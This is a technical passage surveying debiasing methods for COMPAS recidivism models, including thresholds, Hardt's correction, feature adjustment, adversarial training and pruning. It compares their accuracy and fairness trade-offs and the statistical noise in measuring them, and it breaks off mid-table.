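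A simple model based on the charge does change decisions. An equally weighted ensemble flags someone when the accurate model's estimate is above 1 minus the simple model's. If the simple model estimated 0.5 for felonies and 0.4 for misdemeanours, the accurate model's estimate would have to exceed 0.5 for a felony and 0.6 for a misdemeanour. The ensemble would therefore favour whichever group has more people facing misdemeanour charges, without using race or sex directly.

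Zhao and Ng used data on 7,214 defendants, with a random forest or a small neural network as the accurate model. They tested for fairness between men and women and among the four combinations of sex and race, but not between Black and white defendants regardless of sex. For sex, the version with a personal weight substantially reduced the selection-rate gap with little change in accuracy. For the four combined groups, a smaller gap usually came with a larger loss of accuracy.

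When the accurate model was a random forest, no mixture dominated any of the three rival methods on accuracy, selection rates and equalised odds together. One rival, which trains under a fairness constraint, reached a gap between the sexes of 0.3 points at 64.4 per cent accuracy. With the neural network, mixing dominated two of five rivals. These counts favour the mixtures, because Zhao and Ng count a win if any setting they tried beats the rival on the test data. They tried seven values of λ in each of four versions, while each rival had a single result.

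In another test with a deeper neural network, a mixture reached 65.0 per cent accuracy on COMPAS. FRAPPÉ, an older method that adds a learned correction to each prediction, reached 60.2 per cent, with a slightly larger equalised-odds gap and a larger selection-rate gap.

### Removing neurons from a network

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) look for a fairer model inside a neural network that has already learned a bias. Their method, BISE, leaves the network's weights unchanged and learns which neurons to switch off.

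Each neuron, or each filter in an image network, gets a mask value that starts at zero. The network keeps the neuron if the value is zero or above and ignores it if the value is negative. An on-off switch gives training no slope to follow, so the method uses an approximation that treats the switch as if it were smooth. Training adjusts the mask values to minimise two quantities:

- a reweighted loss, which gives more importance to examples that go against the bias
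- a penalty on how much a second, auxiliary classifier can learn about the biased attribute from the network's internal representation

The researchers tested each part separately on images of handwritten digits. The background colour matched the digit in 99 per cent of the training images, so a network could classify most of them correctly from colour alone. Colour and digit were unrelated in the test images, on which the original network was 88.9 per cent accurate.

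| Reweighted loss | Penalty | Accuracy | Share of the network removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.9% | 5.8% |
| Yes | No | 96.0% | 18.5% |
| No | Yes | 91.1% | 18.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 96.1% | 20.9% |

Reweighting accounts for nearly all of the improvement from 91.9 to 96.1 per cent. The penalty mostly made the network smaller. Making it too strong lowered accuracy, probably because hiding the colour took priority over recognising the digit. Pruning removed only some of the colour information, since an auxiliary classifier could still identify the colour 82 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent before pruning.

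De Moura Matos and colleagues also tested BISE on photographs of faces and online comments. In a task where hair colour was strongly associated with gender, accuracy rose from 76.5 to 89.7 per cent after BISE removed about two-thirds of the network. For toxic comments, accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 59.6 to 80.4 per cent, but only to 67.9 when the researchers did not use validation data to choose the mask. BISE also works only if the network already contains a good subnetwork. When colour matched the digit in 99.9 per cent of the training images, pruning raised accuracy only from 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, to 15.7.

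Neither the main experiments nor the supplement uses the COMPAS data, and the gains may not carry over to it because reweighting would have far less to correct. In the digit experiment, an image with the "wrong" colour counts about 890 times as much as one with the expected colour. If "Black and reoffended" and "white and did not reoffend" are the expected combinations in the COMPAS data, they cover only 56 per cent of the defendants. Weighting the four combinations of race and outcome by the inverse of their size, as the researchers did for the faces, would give weights between 0.79 and 1.60.

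A network that ignores background colour does better on the digit test, because the colour has nothing to do with which digit someone wrote. In ProPublica's records, however, race and recorded reoffending are related in both the training and test data. A network that discarded all information about race would also lose some information about age and prior offences, and its measured accuracy would probably fall.

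### When pruning widens the gap

Engineers usually prune networks to make them smaller and faster, without considering fairness. De Moura Matos and colleagues review earlier studies that found a compressed network can match the original's overall accuracy but do worse on groups that are rare in the data or hard to predict, and can be more sensitive to changes in the data. Their own experiment shows that removing neurons does not by itself reduce bias. When they removed the filters with the smallest weights, a standard way to shrink a network, accuracy on the digit test never rose above the original network's. Removing filters at random lowered accuracy faster.

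Overall accuracy can hide this harm because a small group contributes little to it. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the data, a 10-point fall in its accuracy lowers overall accuracy by half a point. White defendants are 40 per cent of the usual COMPAS sample, so the same fall for them would lower overall accuracy by 4 points, which a researcher would notice. Women are 19 per cent of the larger of Bian's two files, so a 10-point fall for them would lower overall accuracy by 1.9 points, less than POAF lost on that file.

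## Experiments that change thresholds, features or learned representations

Reweighting and pruning both alter the model. A researcher can instead keep the model and change how its scores become decisions, or change the information that goes into it. On the COMPAS data, these methods usually lower accuracy by zero to four points, much as reweighing does. They differ more in their side effects than in how much accuracy they lose. Some decide cases partly at random, and several reverse the gap they were meant to close.

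### Separate thresholds

To set group-specific thresholds, a researcher scores defendants whose outcomes are known and calculates each group's selection rate and error rates at every possible threshold. The researcher then picks the pair of thresholds that meets the fairness requirement with the fewest errors. A court using the rule compares each new defendant's score with the threshold for their group, so it needs to know the defendant's race.

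One cut-off per group is enough to equalise one rate, which is all that demographic parity and equal opportunity each require. Equalised odds requires two rates to match, and neither one cut-off per group nor loss reweighting can usually match both.

### Hardt's correction for equalised odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, solved this problem by adding chance. Their simplest version needs only the model's yes-or-no predictions and each person's group:

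1. Measure the true and false positive rates in each group.
2. Define four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original prediction. Each is the chance that the final decision flags such a person.
3. Express each group's new rates in terms of these probabilities. If the final decision flags a share a of those the model flagged and a share b of those it cleared, the new true positive rate is a × TPR + b × (1 − TPR). The false positive rate follows the same formula.
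4. Find the four probabilities that equalise both rates across groups with the lowest expected loss. Every term is linear, so a standard method, linear programming, finds the best solution.

Applied to the audit of COMPAS scores above 4, with accuracy as the goal, the calculation gives:

| Group | Chance of a final flag if the score was above 4 | Chance if it was 4 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 82% | 0% |
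| White | 100% | 16% |

The rule clears about 337 Black defendants and flags about 226 white defendants, all chosen at random, which gives both groups a true positive rate of 58 per cent and a false positive rate of 35 per cent. Accuracy falls from 65.8 to 62.1 per cent because the random selection ignores how close each person was to the cut-off. About 219 of the 337 people cleared went on to reoffend, and about 160 of the 226 flagged did not. Farayola and colleagues' equalised odds optimisation, a method of this kind, also reduced accuracy by about four percentage points.

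When the classifier gives a full score instead of a yes-or-no prediction, random decisions can be limited to the middle of the scale. Each group gets two thresholds. The rule flags everyone above the upper one, clears everyone below the lower one and decides at random in between. This should lose less accuracy than randomising yes-or-no predictions. In *Achieving Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Wadsworth, Vera and Piech (2018) list a result for Hardt's method on COMPAS with 65 per cent accuracy and gaps between groups of 1 point in both error rates. An unadjusted model from another study in the same list has 67 per cent accuracy and gaps of 20 and 30 points.

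Maximising accuracy can also produce a useless classifier that flags nobody. Such a classifier satisfies equalised odds, and *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) allows for cases where this kind of constant prediction is the best solution. If 11 per cent of defendants are arrested for a violent crime, flagging anyone improves accuracy only if the final true positive rate is more than eight times the false positive rate.

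### The objection to lotteries

A lottery treats people with the same record and the same race differently. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) adds that members of one group may be unable to get the same chance of a flag as members of the other, whatever their score. In the example above, a Black defendant with a low score is certain to be cleared, while a white defendant with the lowest possible score still has a 16 per cent chance of a flag. Between the two thresholds, everyone in a group has the same chance of a flag, so differences in score have no effect there, even if the scores are accurate.

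Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, looked for a correction that keeps scores calibrated within each group. They proved that calibration is compatible with equalising only one kind of error across groups, or one weighted sum of both kinds. The best method is to replace a random share of the lower-error group's scores with that group's base rate, which makes its predictions worse until they are as bad as the other group's. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to withholding information at random, especially in criminal justice.

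Even this may be impossible on the COMPAS data. The false positive rate here is the average predicted risk of people who do not reoffend. If risks in each group varied as much as in the earlier example, where they were spread evenly between 1/6 and 5/6, this average would be about 0.45 for Black defendants. For white defendants, it cannot exceed their base rate of 0.39, even if the method withheld every individual score.

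### What a point of fairness costs

Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, compared several corrections on the same COMPAS task. Their baseline was XGBoost, which builds decision trees by boosting, with its default settings. The benchmark compares one privileged and one unprivileged group in each dataset and reports the size of each gap but not its direction. The thresholds, exponentiated gradient reduction and grid search each had one version for demographic parity and one for equalised odds. Grid search trains models under a range of penalties and keeps the best. In the table, errors are in per cent and gaps are in percentage points. The equalised-odds gap appears to be the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

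| Method and target | Error | Selection rate gap | Equalised-odds gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31.6 | 19.4 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Thresholds, parity | 34.4 | 4.2 | 11.2 | 22.7 |
| Thresholds, equalised odds | 35.0 | 6.5 | 7.4 | 16.3 |
| Exponentiated gradient, parity | 32.9 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 16.1 |
| Exponentiated gradient, equalised odds | 33.2 | 8.3 | 8.5 | 16.4 |
| Grid search, parity | 32.7 | 4.7 | 11.2 | 17.6 |
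| Grid search, equalised odds | 32.3 | 21.3 | 22.4 | 8.8 |

Setting thresholds for parity lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and narrowed the selection-rate gap by 15.2 points, so accuracy fell by 0.18 points for each point of gap closed. For the same adjustment, the loss per point is twice as large when the gap is measured by equalised odds, and more than four times as large when it is measured by false positive rates. The next table gives the accuracy lost per point of gap closed.

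| Measure of the gap | Thresholds, parity | Thresholds, equalised odds | Exponentiated gradient, parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| True positive rate | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Equalised odds | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| False positive rate | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Precision | gap widened by 15.2 | gap widened by 8.8 | gap widened by 8.6 |

Setting thresholds for parity widened the precision gap by exactly as much as it narrowed the selection-rate gap. Someone who shares Northpointe's view of fairness would say the method made the classifier less accurate and less fair.

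In theory, setting a separate threshold for each group achieves parity with the smallest loss of accuracy, but here it lost twice as much accuracy as exponentiated gradient reduction. Poor calibration is a likely reason, since thresholds change the decisions that reduce accuracy least only if the predicted probabilities near the cut-off are accurate. Grid search for equalised odds widened the equalised-odds gap. Some of the threshold runs for parity probably overshot and favoured the other group, because the average ratio of selection rates was 0.96, closer to 1 than an average gap of 4.2 percentage points would allow if every run had favoured the same group.

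Rosenblatt and Witter also let models abstain from their least certain predictions. Each of four uncertainty measures excluded 11 to 13 per cent of defendants. Error among the rest fell to between 28.7 and 30.5 per cent, but the selection-rate gap rose slightly, to between 20 and 21 points. Abstaining removes the people whose risk is close to 1/2, whose decisions a fairness adjustment can change with the least loss of accuracy.

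### Why deleting the race column does little

Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", the common assumption that a model is fair if it is not given race, because race can be predicted from other features, which they call "redundant encodings". Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, tested six features of the COMPAS data: age, sex, prior offences and three counts of juvenile charges. For each one, an association with race as strong as the one they found would arise by chance less than once in three million samples. The evidence was strongest for prior offences and age, the two features that best predict reoffending.

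Johndrow and Lum trained a random forest without race as an input, and its false positive rate was still 24 per cent for African-American defendants and 13 per cent for white defendants. Like Angelino and colleagues' rule lists, the forest can produce this gap through age and prior offences, without inferring anyone's race.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues also tested the opposite approach in *Interpretations are Useful* (2020, first posted in 2019). They added a penalty to the training loss that depends on how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and used it to make a small neural network rely more on race and its interactions with other features. This was meant to let the network learn, for example, that age or prior offences are distributed differently in each group. The table gives averages over five runs, in per cent.

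| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 67.8 | 47 | 22 |
| Race hidden | 68.5 | 44 | 23 |
| More reliance on race | 68.8 | 39 | 20 |

Hiding race from the network narrowed the gap in false positive rates from 25 points to 21, and making the network rely on race more narrowed it to 19. The false positive rates for Black defendants had standard deviations of two to four points, so the difference between the last two models may be due to chance. Both groups' false positive rates fell in the last model, which would also happen if the network flagged fewer people overall. Rieger and colleagues did not report false negative rates, which would show whether this explains the drop. Farič and Bratko found that adding race to a logistic regression widened its gaps, so giving a model race does not reliably help. The effect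 depends on whether the training method uses race to correct the gap.

### Removing race from the other features

If other features carry information about race, a researcher can try to remove that information before training. Johndrow and Lum replaced each value with its rank within the person's racial group, then converted the rank back using the distribution for everyone. A Black defendant whose number of prior offences was at the 70th percentile among Black defendants would get the number at the 70th percentile for all defendants. They adjusted the features one at a time, accounting for those already adjusted, because combinations of features can reveal race even when no single feature does. Many people have the same number of offences, so the method breaks ties at random, and Johndrow and Lum averaged over 50 adjusted datasets to keep individual predictions from depending on how the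 ties were broken.

Afterwards, the predicted risks had nearly the same distribution in each group. The chance of ranking a reoffender above a non-reoffender fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, and accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 stayed at 67 per cent for African-American defendants and 68 per cent for white defendants. But the false positive rates became 18 per cent for African-American defendants and 22 per cent for white defendants, so the African-American rate went from 11 points above the white rate to 4 points below it. The precision gap widened from 4 points to 12.

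The theory predicts this reversal when a method equalises selection rates between groups with different base rates. Johndrow and Lum would not count it as a failure, because they regard arrests as a racially biased record of crime and so reject error rates based on arrests as the standard of fairness.

In *Debiasing representations by removing unwanted variation due to protected attributes*, Bower, Niss and colleagues (2018) used a simpler adjustment. They compared Black and white defendants with similar outcomes, such as those who did not reoffend, estimated how much each feature differed by race within these groups, and subtracted the difference. If Black defendants had on average two more prior offences than white defendants with the same outcome, the method would subtract two from every Black defendant's count. They trained a logistic regression on the adjusted features and averaged the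 results over 30 splits of the data.

The result depended on the cut-off. When the model flagged the riskiest fifth of defendants, debiasing raised the false negative rate for Black defendants from 62 to 68 per cent and lowered it for white defendants from 81 to 72 per cent. The gap shrank from nearly 20 points to 4, and accuracy fell from 61 to 60 per cent. The gap in false positive rates also closed, if the paper's printed rates of 0.9 are misprints for 0.09.

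When the model flagged the riskier half, accuracy fell from 67 to 65 per cent and the false negative gap again shrank to 4 points, this time in the opposite direction. The false positive rate fell from 40 to 27 per cent for Black defendants and rose from 22 to 42 per cent for white defendants, so the gap reversed from +18 points to −15.

Subtracting an average is a likely cause. A few people with very long records raise the average number of prior offences, so the difference in averages can be larger than the difference between typical members of the two groups. Subtracting that difference from everyone then overcorrects for people in the middle of the range, where the lower cut-off falls. Johndrow and Lum's method avoids this problem by using ranks.

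### Training against an adversary

Wadsworth and colleagues left the features alone and changed what the model learned from them. They trained two neural networks together. The main network predicted reoffending, and a second one, the adversary, learned to predict race from the main network's output. The main network minimised:

loss = prediction loss − α × adversary's loss

If the adversary can predict race from the output, its loss is small and the main network's total loss is high. Training therefore favours predictions that carry little information about race, and α controls how strongly. If the adversary is also given the true outcome, the method targets equalised odds instead of parity. The method needs data on race only during training.

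With α set to 1, the selection-rate gap fell from 21 points to 2, the false negative gap from 27 to 2 and the false positive gap from 15 to 1. Accuracy stayed at 70 per cent, and the ranking measure fell from 0.72 to 0.70. Calibration was slightly worse than for the COMPAS scores.

These are the best figures of any method in this section, but they come from one chosen model without a measure of spread, and the data were unusual. The training and test sets together had 10,443 Black and white defendants, while ProPublica's two-year file has 6,150, so the larger sample must include repeated records or people with a shorter follow-up. In the usual sample, a model this accurate with equal error rates would still have a selection-rate gap of about 5 points. All three gaps were close to zero here, so the two groups probably had closer base rates, which would make the task easier.

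Later results from adversarial training were more modest. Di Gennaro and colleagues, whose own method is described next, trained the same kind of model on COMPAS at many settings, and half of the models had a selection-rate ratio below 0.77.

### Changing as few predictions as possible

Debiasing a model can change many decisions that contributed nothing to the gap. This is a problem for an organisation whose experts have already tested the old model and would have to test the new one again. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, therefore developed COMMOD, a method that edits an existing model while changing few predictions. It multiplies the old model's log-odds by a factor r, which depends on the person's features:

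new probability = σ(r × old log-odds)

The function σ converts log-odds back to a probability. If the factor r is 1, nothing changes, and if r is negative, the decision flips. Training combines the ordinary prediction loss, an adversary, and a penalty on the squared distance between r and 1. The factor is a weighted sum of a few "concepts", each built from a small number of features, so that a person can see which defendants the edit affects. The edited model does not need a defendant's race as an input.

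The initial classifier on COMPAS was a logistic regression with 65.8 per cent accuracy and a selection-rate ratio of 0.631. In a worked example with two concepts, COMMOD raised the ratio from 0.60 to 0.78, lowered accuracy from 66 to 62 per cent and changed 8 per cent of the predictions. A changed prediction was more likely under one concept, which mainly identified older people, and less likely under the other, which identified a category of crime.

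Accuracy fell by 4 points although only 8 per cent of predictions changed, so about three-quarters of the changed predictions must have gone from right to wrong. Flipping 8 per cent at random would lower the accuracy of a model that is right 66 per cent of the time by only about 2.6 points. Rounding could account for some of the difference, but the edit was clearly not concentrated on people near the threshold. The penalty may be partly responsible. Reversing a decision requires a negative r however confident the old model was, so the penalty does not steer changes towards borderline cases.

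Across many settings, COMMOD changed fewer predictions than other methods at similar levels of accuracy and fairness, although the difference was small among the least fair models. Its trade-off between accuracy and fairness was better than FRAPPÉ's on COMPAS and almost as good as adversarial training's. Methods that used race when making decisions generally did better than all of these.

Minimizing the number of changed predictions can also favor one kind of change over another. Di Gennaro and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of changes, the ratio of selection rates improves most if every change is of one kind, either adding positive predictions in one group or removing them in the other. In the COMPAS audit, raising the ratio of flagged shares from 0.57 to 0.80 would take 516 changes by clearing Black defendants but only 274 by flagging more white defendants, so a method that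 only minimized changes would flag more people. Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that the proof ignores accuracy, and COMMOD itself does not follow this rule.

### The methods side by side

The table's figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the studies use different samples, features, cut-offs and measures of the gap. Accuracy before any adjustment ranges from 61 to 70 per cent, so an adjusted model with 67 per cent accuracy in one study may be no better than one with 65 per cent in another. Accuracy is given in per cent and gaps in percentage points. Signed gaps are Black minus white. For COMMOD, the gap is given as a ratio, where 1 means parity.

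| Method | Accuracy, before → after | Gap, before → after | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt's correction, calculated from the audit | 65.8 → 62.1 | False positive rate: +20.3 → 0 | 5,278 Black and white defendants, no separate test set |
| Thresholds for parity (Rosenblatt and Witter) | 68.4 → 65.6 | Selection rate: 19.4 → 4.2 | Privileged and unprivileged groups, repeated runs |
| Exponentiated gradient for parity (Rosenblatt and Witter) | 68.4 → 67.1 | Selection rate: 19.4 → 4.1 | Same as above |
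| Race hidden (Rieger and colleagues) | 67.8 → 68.5 | False positive rate: +25 → +21 | Black and white defendants, five runs |
| More reliance on race (Rieger and colleagues) | 67.8 → 68.8 | False positive rate: +25 → +19 | Same as above |
| Ranks within race (Johndrow and Lum) | Black 67 → 67, white 68 → 68 | False positive rate: +11 → −4 | Several racial groups, 50 adjusted datasets |
| Subtracting racial differences, riskiest fifth flagged (Bower and colleagues) | 61 → 60 | False negative rate: −19 → −4 | Black and white defendants in the two-year file, 30 splits |
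| The same, riskier half flagged | 67 → 65 | False positive rate: +18 → −15 | Same as above |
| Adversarial training (Wadsworth and colleagues) | 70 → 70 | Selection rate: 21 → 2 | 8,230 training and 2,213 test records, one model |
| COMMOD (Di Gennaro and colleagues) | 66 → 62 | Selection-rate ratio: 0.60 → 0.78 | 30 per cent of the data held out, one example |

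## Repeated trials: overshoot, noise and partial debiasing

Several of the results so far come from a single train-test split of the COMPAS data, and others average only five or ten splits. On a dataset this small, a different split can move a fairness gap by several points and sometimes reverse it. Researchers who repeat their experiments many times can estimate how much of an improvement or overshoot is due to chance.

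### How uncertain a single result is

Suppose a researcher holds out 30 per cent of the 5,278 defendants, or 1,583 people, and the model is right about 67 per cent of them. The standard error is the typical distance between this figure and the model's accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar defendants:

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,583) = 0.012, or 1.2 points

The false positive rate uses only the people who did not reoffend, about 454 Black and 384 white defendants in this test set. With the audit's rates of 0.423 and 0.220, the standard error of the gap is:

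√(0.423 × 0.577 / 454 + 0.220 × 0.780 / 384) = 0.031, or 3.1 points

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 6 points either side of the measured gap. The selection-rate gap is calculated from everyone in the test set and has a standard error of 2.5 points. The false negative gap has the largest standard error, 3.8 points, because the test set contains only about 247 white reoffenders.

If an adjustment brings the true gap in false positive rates to exactly zero, the measured gap will fall below zero in about half of all splits. The measured gap will also be negative in about a quarter of splits when the true gap is +2 points, and in a tenth when it is +4. A small negative gap on one split is therefore weak evidence of overshoot. Reporting only the absolute gap hides its direction and would give a model with no true gap an average gap of about 2.5 points.

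Averaging over many splits reduces noise only up to a point, because every split reuses the same 5,278 people. Even if all of them were test cases, the false positive gap would have a standard error of 1.7 points. Farayola and colleagues' best combination of methods had a gap of 0.02 points, compared with 0.3 without reweighing, a difference too small to detect with this dataset.

Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, tested one model on two different samples of held-out COMPAS defendants and drew its fairness-accuracy trade-off curve for each. Between 62 and 66 per cent accuracy, one curve showed clearly larger fairness gaps than the other. A reader who thought the curves came from two competing methods would have concluded that one method was fairer in that range, although the model was the same.

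### Comparing two models on the same people

Before-and-after comparisons are more precise when both models are tested on the same defendants. If those defendants are unusually easy to predict, both accuracies rise, so most of this chance variation cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. Only defendants whose predictions change affect the difference.

If an adjustment changes 10 per cent of predictions and about half of the changes are correct, the standard error of the change in accuracy is √(0.10 / 1,583), or 0.8 percentage points, when both models are tested on the same 1,583 people. It would be 1.7 points if each model had a separate test set. If the adjustment clears 10 per cent of Black non-reoffenders and flags another 10 per cent of white non-reoffenders, the false positive gap narrows by 20 points, with a standard error of 2.1 points on a shared test set or 4.5 points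 on separate ones.

Pairing makes the estimate of the reduction more precise, but the remaining gap still has a standard error of about 3 points. A researcher can therefore be confident that an adjustment greatly narrowed the gap without knowing whether it overshot.

These calculations also treat the trained model as fixed. Retraining it on other defendants, or with another random seed, adds variation. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that the fairness scores of neural networks varied widely between training runs, and even between successive passes through the data in one run, while the F1 score stayed fairly stable. It traced the variation to uncertain predictions for the minority group. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, six runs differed only in their random seed. For Black speakers, the spread between runs was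 2.7 times as wide as the interval calculated from one run. The ratio may differ for recidivism models, but the result shows that an error bar based on the test set alone can be much too narrow.

### Three causes of overshoot

A reversed gap can come from sampling noise, from an adjustment that is too strong, or from optimising one measure and evaluating on another. To tell these apart, a researcher needs the signed gap on both measures, averaged over many splits, at more than one strength of adjustment.

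| Cause | Average gap on the measure targeted | Average gap on the measure used to judge | Effect of a weaker adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Near zero, with a sign that varies between splits | Near zero | The original gap reopens |
| Adjustment too strong | Past zero | Usually past zero | Both gaps move back towards zero |
| Two different measures | Near zero | Past zero | The judged gap closes and the targeted gap reopens |

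The reweighing that Hastings Blow and colleagues applied to a random forest was probably too strong. Reweighing aims for equal selection rates, but the forest ended with a selection-rate gap of −14.6 points. On a test set of 1,583, that gap would be almost six standard errors from zero, so sampling error in the test set alone is unlikely to explain it.

The false positive gap reversed for a different reason in Johndrow and Lum's study, which equalised predicted risk between groups with unequal base rates. A weaker adjustment would have closed that gap but left one in selection rates. The remedy in this case is to decide which measure matters.

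A researcher also needs each group's own rates, because the gap between groups can shrink when predictions get worse for one of them, as in Saini and colleagues' example of six people.

### A hundred splits of nine datasets

Agrawal and colleagues ran nine debiasing experiments in 2020, each on a different dataset with its own protected attribute and fairness measure. The COMPAS experiment used race as the protected attribute and equal false positive rates as the fairness measure. The other datasets covered subjects such as income, credit, bank marketing and heart disease.

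They trained a random forest with default settings and applied three methods to it. Two were already familiar, Kamiran and Calders' reweighing and the equalised odds correction, which flips some predictions at random. The third, their own NLinProg, also flips predictions at random, but the researcher can choose which measures of fairness and performance it optimises. They repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times, which gave 100 splits per experiment.

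The fairness measure is the smaller group rate divided by the larger, so 1 means parity. The audit's false positive rates would give 0.52. The debiased model's fairness ratio and accuracy are then each divided by the original model's. The fairness ratio doesn't show which group has the higher rate, so if debiasing reverses a gap and leaves it just as large, the method appears to have done nothing.

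In nearly all the experiments, the fairness results varied widely, and on many splits the debiased model was less fair than the original. Accuracy usually fell, sometimes severely. On COMPAS, the equalised odds correction left both fairness and accuracy essentially unchanged. At least one of the other two methods apparently reached full fairness there, since COMPAS was not among the four datasets on which every method fell short. COMPAS was also not among the five datasets on which greater fairness visibly went with lower accuracy.

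It is surprising that the equalised odds correction failed, since the same kind of correction closes the whole false positive gap when applied to the audit's figures. Overfitting is a likely explanation. A default random forest fits its training data almost perfectly, so its error rates there are close to zero for both groups, and a correction calculated from those predictions would change little. Agrawal and colleagues report that debiasing methods tend to overfit the training data. If overfitting was the cause, a correction fitted to separate validation data could have worked much better.

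Small test sets probably account for much of the scatter too. In ten-fold cross-validation, each test set is a tenth of the data, or about 528 people in the usual COMPAS sample, so the false positive gap has a standard error of 5.4 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues also found large variation on COMPAS when they used Prejudice Remover, which penalises a model when its predictions depend on group membership.

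### The bias-variance explanation

Agrawal and colleagues explain the scatter as a trade-off between bias and variance. A fairness constraint removes a systematic difference between groups, but it makes the result more sensitive to the particular sample. To show this, they consider an objective that combines the two goals:

λ × error + (1 − λ) × fairness penalty

They prove that on m people the measured objective varies around its true value with a variance of roughly V/m. The fairness penalty adds this term to V:

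(1 − λ)² × Σ k² × σ² / π

The sum runs over the groups. π is a group's share of the data, σ² is the variance of the fairness measure within the group, and k is how steeply the penalty responds to a change in that group's rate. Dividing by π makes the term large when a group is small. In simulations with 20,000 artificial records, fairness scores varied much more when one group was rare, as expected.

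The main difficulty with COMPAS is the small number of records, and the imbalance in group sizes matters little. If k and σ are the same in both groups, the term depends on the sum of 1/π over the groups, which is 4.2 for groups of 60 and 40 per cent and 4.0 for equal groups. It would be 21 if one group made up 5 per cent of the data.

The theorem is also not enough to support the explanation, because it covers only the measurement of a fixed classifier's performance on a sample. It shows why fairness is harder to measure than accuracy, but not whether debiasing makes the trained models themselves more variable. Testing that requires training the models repeatedly.

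### Adjusting part of the way

If full debiasing adds noise, a weaker version might give fairer models in practice. Agrawal and colleagues tested this with a strength setting s from 0 (no adjustment) to 1 (full adjustment). For reweighing, each person's weight becomes:

(1 − s) × 1 + s × full weight

For the two methods that flip predictions, they multiplied each flipping probability by s. At half strength, Kamiran and Calders' weights for the COMPAS data would be 0.95 for Black reoffenders, 1.06 for Black non-reoffenders, 1.10 for white reoffenders and 0.93 for white non-reoffenders. If race is an input, this is like using thresholds of 0.53 for Black defendants and 0.46 for white defendants, instead of the full-strength 0.55 and 0.42. Under the square law, half strength would remove about 10 points of the selection-rate gap and lower accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 20 points and 0.6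 points at full strength.

Partial debiasing produced fairer classifiers than full debiasing in 12 of the 27 combinations of dataset and method. This supports trying several levels of debiasing, but 12 is fewer than half, so it does not make partial debiasing the better default.

The curves for gradually increasing debiasing strength come from income data, with predictive parity as the measure of fairness. Reweighing barely changed the results. The equalised odds correction steadily lowered both accuracy and predictive parity, because it targets a different measure. NLinProg, which targeted predictive parity directly, improved it but lowered accuracy somewhat, and did not come close to full parity.

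A simple calculation suggests when stopping early should help. Let g be the original gap, and suppose an adjustment of strength s removes s × g on average, with a standard deviation of s × v between training samples. The average squared gap that remains is:

(1 − s)² × g² + s² × v²

The best adjustment strength is s = g² / (g² + v²), where g is the original gap and v is the size of the noise. With v at 5 points, the best strength is 0.94 for an original gap of 20 points and 0.5 for a gap of 5 points. Gaps on COMPAS usually start at 15 to 25 points, so noise alone justifies stopping only slightly short of the full adjustment. The rising loss of accuracy and the risk of reversing the gap on another measure are better reasons to stop earlier.

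Later researchers have varied the strength of an adjustment on COMPAS itself. Di Gennaro and colleagues traced COMMOD's trade-off curves by searching over its settings, including fairness weights of up to 10. Taufiq and colleagues trained a single neural network that takes the fairness weight as an extra input. It is trained on many weights, so the user can later choose any of them without retraining. On COMPAS, the selection-rate gap grew gradually as accuracy rose, so there were useful settings between no adjustment and a full one.

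Taufiq and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the best achievable trade-off curve, using a tenth of each dataset. With 528 people, one of their four methods, Hoeffding's inequality, gives an accuracy interval of plus or minus 5.9 percentage points. This is wide, since good models are only about 14 points more accurate than flagging nobody. Even so, across four datasets and three fairness measures, 45 per cent of the results from adversarial training fell on the worse side of the intervals, so chance alone could not explain them. The share was 2 per cent for separate networks trained at each fairness weight. The experiments measured the whole trade-off but did not test whether partial adjustments hold up better on new data than full ones.

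### Does averaging many models remove the gap?

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) contradict most debiasing research in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. They argue that models trained on COMPAS are already close to fair on average, and that other studies found large gaps because they looked at too few models.

They split the data ten times, and for each split trained 101 models on random resamples of the training set. For every person in the test set, they calculated "self-consistency", the chance that two of the models agree. If B₁ of the B models flag someone and B₀ do not, it is:

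1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

The value is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With random forests, about half of the defendants had values below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had values close to 0.5. For that quarter, the prediction depended almost entirely on which model the researcher happened to train.

Cooper and colleagues' ensemble takes a majority vote but makes no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency is below 0.75, so at least 87 of the 101 models must agree before it makes a prediction. A second version replaces each model with an ensemble of 51, which raises agreement and reduces abstentions. For logistic regression, they report false positive gaps between white and non-white defendants of only 1.8 to 3.0 points.

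However, their tables report false positives as a share of the whole group, while the ordinary false positive rate is a share of only those who did not reoffend. In each group, the reported false positive and false negative rates add up to the total error rate, which happens only if both are divided by the whole group. Because a larger share of white defendants did not reoffend, dividing by the whole group makes the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants look smaller. The same calculation would shrink the gap in ProPublica's audit from 20.3 points to 6.8.

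The selection rates in the same tables are enough to calculate the usual measures. The table below gives the results for logistic regression. Gaps are in percentage points, non-white minus white. The two ensemble columns cover only the people for whom the ensemble made a prediction.

| Measure | Single models, average | Ensemble with abstention | Ensemble of ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
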